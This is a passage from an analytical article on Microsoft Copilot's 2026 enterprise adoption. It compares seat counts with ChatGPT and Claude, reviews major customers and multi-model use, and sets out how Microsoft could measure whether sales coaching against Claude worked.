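On these numbers, Copilot had about twice as many seats as ChatGPT. Claude's figure isn't comparable because it counts business customers, which could have two employees or 200,000. Microsoft was comparing its own count with either its estimates of rivals' numbers or figures they had announced earlier, and all of these companies have grown since.

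In October, Kanchwala described Anthropic as the leader in business adoption in the United States. If that ranking counts each company once, a start-up with five Claude accounts has the same weight as a bank with 200,000 Copilot seats, so Anthropic could lead even if Microsoft has far more users.

Greg DeMichillie, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, argued from the January numbers that Office was little advantage in getting people to pay for AI. He pointed out that OpenAI had claimed about 35 million paying users the previous summer without an office suite to attract them. He acknowledged that the comparison was loose, because most of OpenAI's customers were consumers. Microsoft has since doubled its seats, which weakens his argument, though discounts and bundles may have helped.

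### The largest customers

Microsoft's biggest announced Copilot customers in 2026 include:

- Accenture, with over 740,000 seats by April
- NHS England, which is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff
- EY, which deployed the E7 bundle to 400,000 employees
- Volkswagen, which announced plans in October to give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees
- KPMG, which is expanding Copilot across a workforce of more than 276,000
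- HSBC, which committed to 200,000 seats

These numbers are large, but not all of them are for completed deployments. EY has already deployed Copilot, while HSBC has committed to it and Volkswagen plans to. Employees who have Copilot may also rarely use it.

Several of the largest buyers of Copilot are consulting firms, and the IT services companies Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro each bought at least 60,000 seats. These firms help other companies install Microsoft's products, so they have good reason to learn Copilot and be seen using it, even if some of their staff would prefer another assistant. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence of quality than a hospital's or a carmaker's.

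NHS England decided on its rollout after a trial in which, according to Satya Nadella, Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day. Nadella didn't say whether anyone timed the work or employees estimated the saving themselves. The trial can't show whether Claude or ChatGPT would have saved them more.

AT&T has fewer seats, at 18,000, but is a more informative case. Parekh reports that it relies on Copilot for the "lion's share" of its personal productivity automation. AT&T therefore seems to use Copilot regularly for real work, though "lion's share" implies that it also uses other tools.

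Some companies use more than one AI assistant. In spring 2024 the drug company Amgen announced plans to buy Copilot for 20,000 employees, and Microsoft promoted it in three case studies. Thirteen months later, Amgen had expanded its use of ChatGPT because employees liked it for research and for summarising scientific documents. Sean Bruich, a senior vice president, said OpenAI had done "a tremendous job making their product fun to use". He also called Copilot "a pretty important tool", particularly with Outlook and Teams. Amgen later clarified that it used both, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot is "pretty important" but customers still prefer ChatGPT*.

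Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI's models at the time, so Amgen's employees were mostly reacting to the software around the models. Copilot also often got OpenAI's new features weeks after ChatGPT did. Microsoft has since added Claude, Agent Mode and Copilot Cowork, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times, so the case is too old to show which product Amgen's scientists would prefer now. The practice of using one assistant for email and meetings and another for research may have lasted better.

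Bayer has combined several models without leaving Microsoft. It committed to at least 90,000 Copilot seats and used models on Foundry to build its own platform for AI agents, which has more than 20,000 monthly users. Microsoft said in January that over 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Foundry, and by April the number had doubled. Those customers want a choice of models, but many are happy to buy them from Microsoft.

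### Whether customers want one system and cheaper models

Jay Parikh told sales staff to sell an "end-to-end system", and sales of the E7 bundle suggest that many large customers want one. Hundreds of enterprise customers bought millions of E7 seats within two months of the bundle's launch. By October thousands of customers had bought it, including BlackRock and New South Wales's health department.

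However, some of the 10 million Copilot seats that Microsoft added between April and June probably came from companies that bought the bundle. Some of these companies may have bought it mainly for the security software or Agent 365, in which case their employees would have Copilot even if nobody there had compared Copilot with Claude.

Nadella forecast in July that customers would spend the next year tracking their AI costs and moving to cheaper models. Some have started to. Foundry's revenue from open-source models, which are usually cheaper, rose tenfold in a year, though Microsoft did not disclose the starting figure. Unilever trained one of Microsoft's MAI models on records from a system it had first built with more advanced models.

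Other customers spent more on the best models. Hood said that between July and September Azure earned more per token than Microsoft had expected, partly because of demand for high-quality models. Nadella praised OpenAI's latest models. A company can cut costs on routine work and still pay a high price for difficult work, so neither trend shows that customers generally prefer Microsoft's cheaper models.

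In Copilot, 90% of queries use Auto, the setting where Microsoft's router chooses the model. But customers who pay only for seats save nothing when the router picks a cheaper model, so their use of Auto isn't evidence that they want cheaper models.

### Other reasons for growth since July

Microsoft hasn't published enough to show how many Copilot seats it sold after the coaching. The next count is due in January 2027, but even a large increase could have many causes besides the July sessions.

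Copilot was already growing quickly. Microsoft added about 5 million seats between January and March, when it also spent more on advertising Copilot, and about 10 million between April and June. Another large increase would partly continue that trend. The growth in daily users also probably includes people whose employers bought seats in the spring but took a few months to hand them out.

Copilot also changed after Andreou compared it with Claude in July, so a salesperson demonstrating it in November was showing customers a different product. In September Microsoft announced a new version that combined Chat, Cowork, Code and Autopilot. On 17 November Spataro (2026) announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that the new home screen and a version of Office inside Copilot were generally available.

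Better models may have mattered even more. *Copilot dans Excel* (Grumiaux, 2026) reported on 3 December that Nadella had admitted the models were once too weak for Copilot to do complex work in Excel. If customers bought Copilot because Claude helped it work in spreadsheets, some of the credit belongs to Anthropic, whose product the sales staff were criticising.

Microsoft also changed its pricing through discounts, the E7 bundle and usage charges. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, describes how Microsoft tried to teach customers when a per-user licence is enough and when they should pay by use. Sales staff therefore had to explain complicated new pricing while also explaining the comparison with Claude.

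In July, Microsoft also changed how it sells by launching Frontier Co., a division with 6,000 industry and engineering experts who work inside customers' organisations. A customer might buy more Copilot seats after one of these engineers automates its invoicing, without ever having heard the criticism of Claude.

In the only direct comment on sales performance since July, Hood told investors in October that "weaker sales execution" had held back some older Microsoft 365 products. Annual growth in Microsoft 365 business seats slowed from 6% to 5%. She said Microsoft was still adjusting its sales methods to balance these products with Copilot, E7 and usage-based services. Sales staff may have spent more time on Copilot and less on everything else, in which case any gain in Copilot seats came partly at the expense of other sales. Hood didn't link the problem to the July sessions, though, and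 it could have other causes.

### How Microsoft could measure the effect

Microsoft would need records of individual sales. The most useful would cover customers who were considering both Copilot and a named rival, because criticism of Claude should matter most to them. In each case, Microsoft would have to know when the sales process began, whether the salesperson had been coached, what discount the customer received and which product the customer chose. The start date matters because a large company can take months to choose a product, so many deals that closed in September must have begun before 14 July.

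It would also need a comparison group. Suppose coached staff won 40% of their contests with Claude before July and 50% afterwards. Over the same months, staff who had not yet received the coaching went from 40% to 47%. Both groups had the same new features and prices to sell, so the coaching's effect would be the difference between the two improvements:

(50 − 40) − (47 − 40) = 3 percentage points

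The calculation works only if the two groups had similar customers and would have improved at the same rate without the coaching. Microsoft could best have ensured this by choosing at random which teams to coach first. It presented the strategy to its sales force in the same week, so it may have no uncoached staff of its own to use as a comparison. It could try using some of the roughly 500,000 partner companies that also sell its products, but partners tend to have different customers and may have received the same talking points.

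A small effect would also take many sales to detect. With the formula and error rates used for the product tests, Microsoft would need about 4,350 contests in each group to distinguish a 50% success rate from 47%. It may have that many if it includes smaller customers, but a few wins against Claude at famous companies would be very weak evidence.

Microsoft should track whether customers use the Copilot seats they buy. A salesperson might persuade a customer that Claude is slow and inaccurate, but the customer's employees might ignore Copilot and keep using Claude. The sale would count as a success in 2026, but the customer could cancel those seats at renewal.
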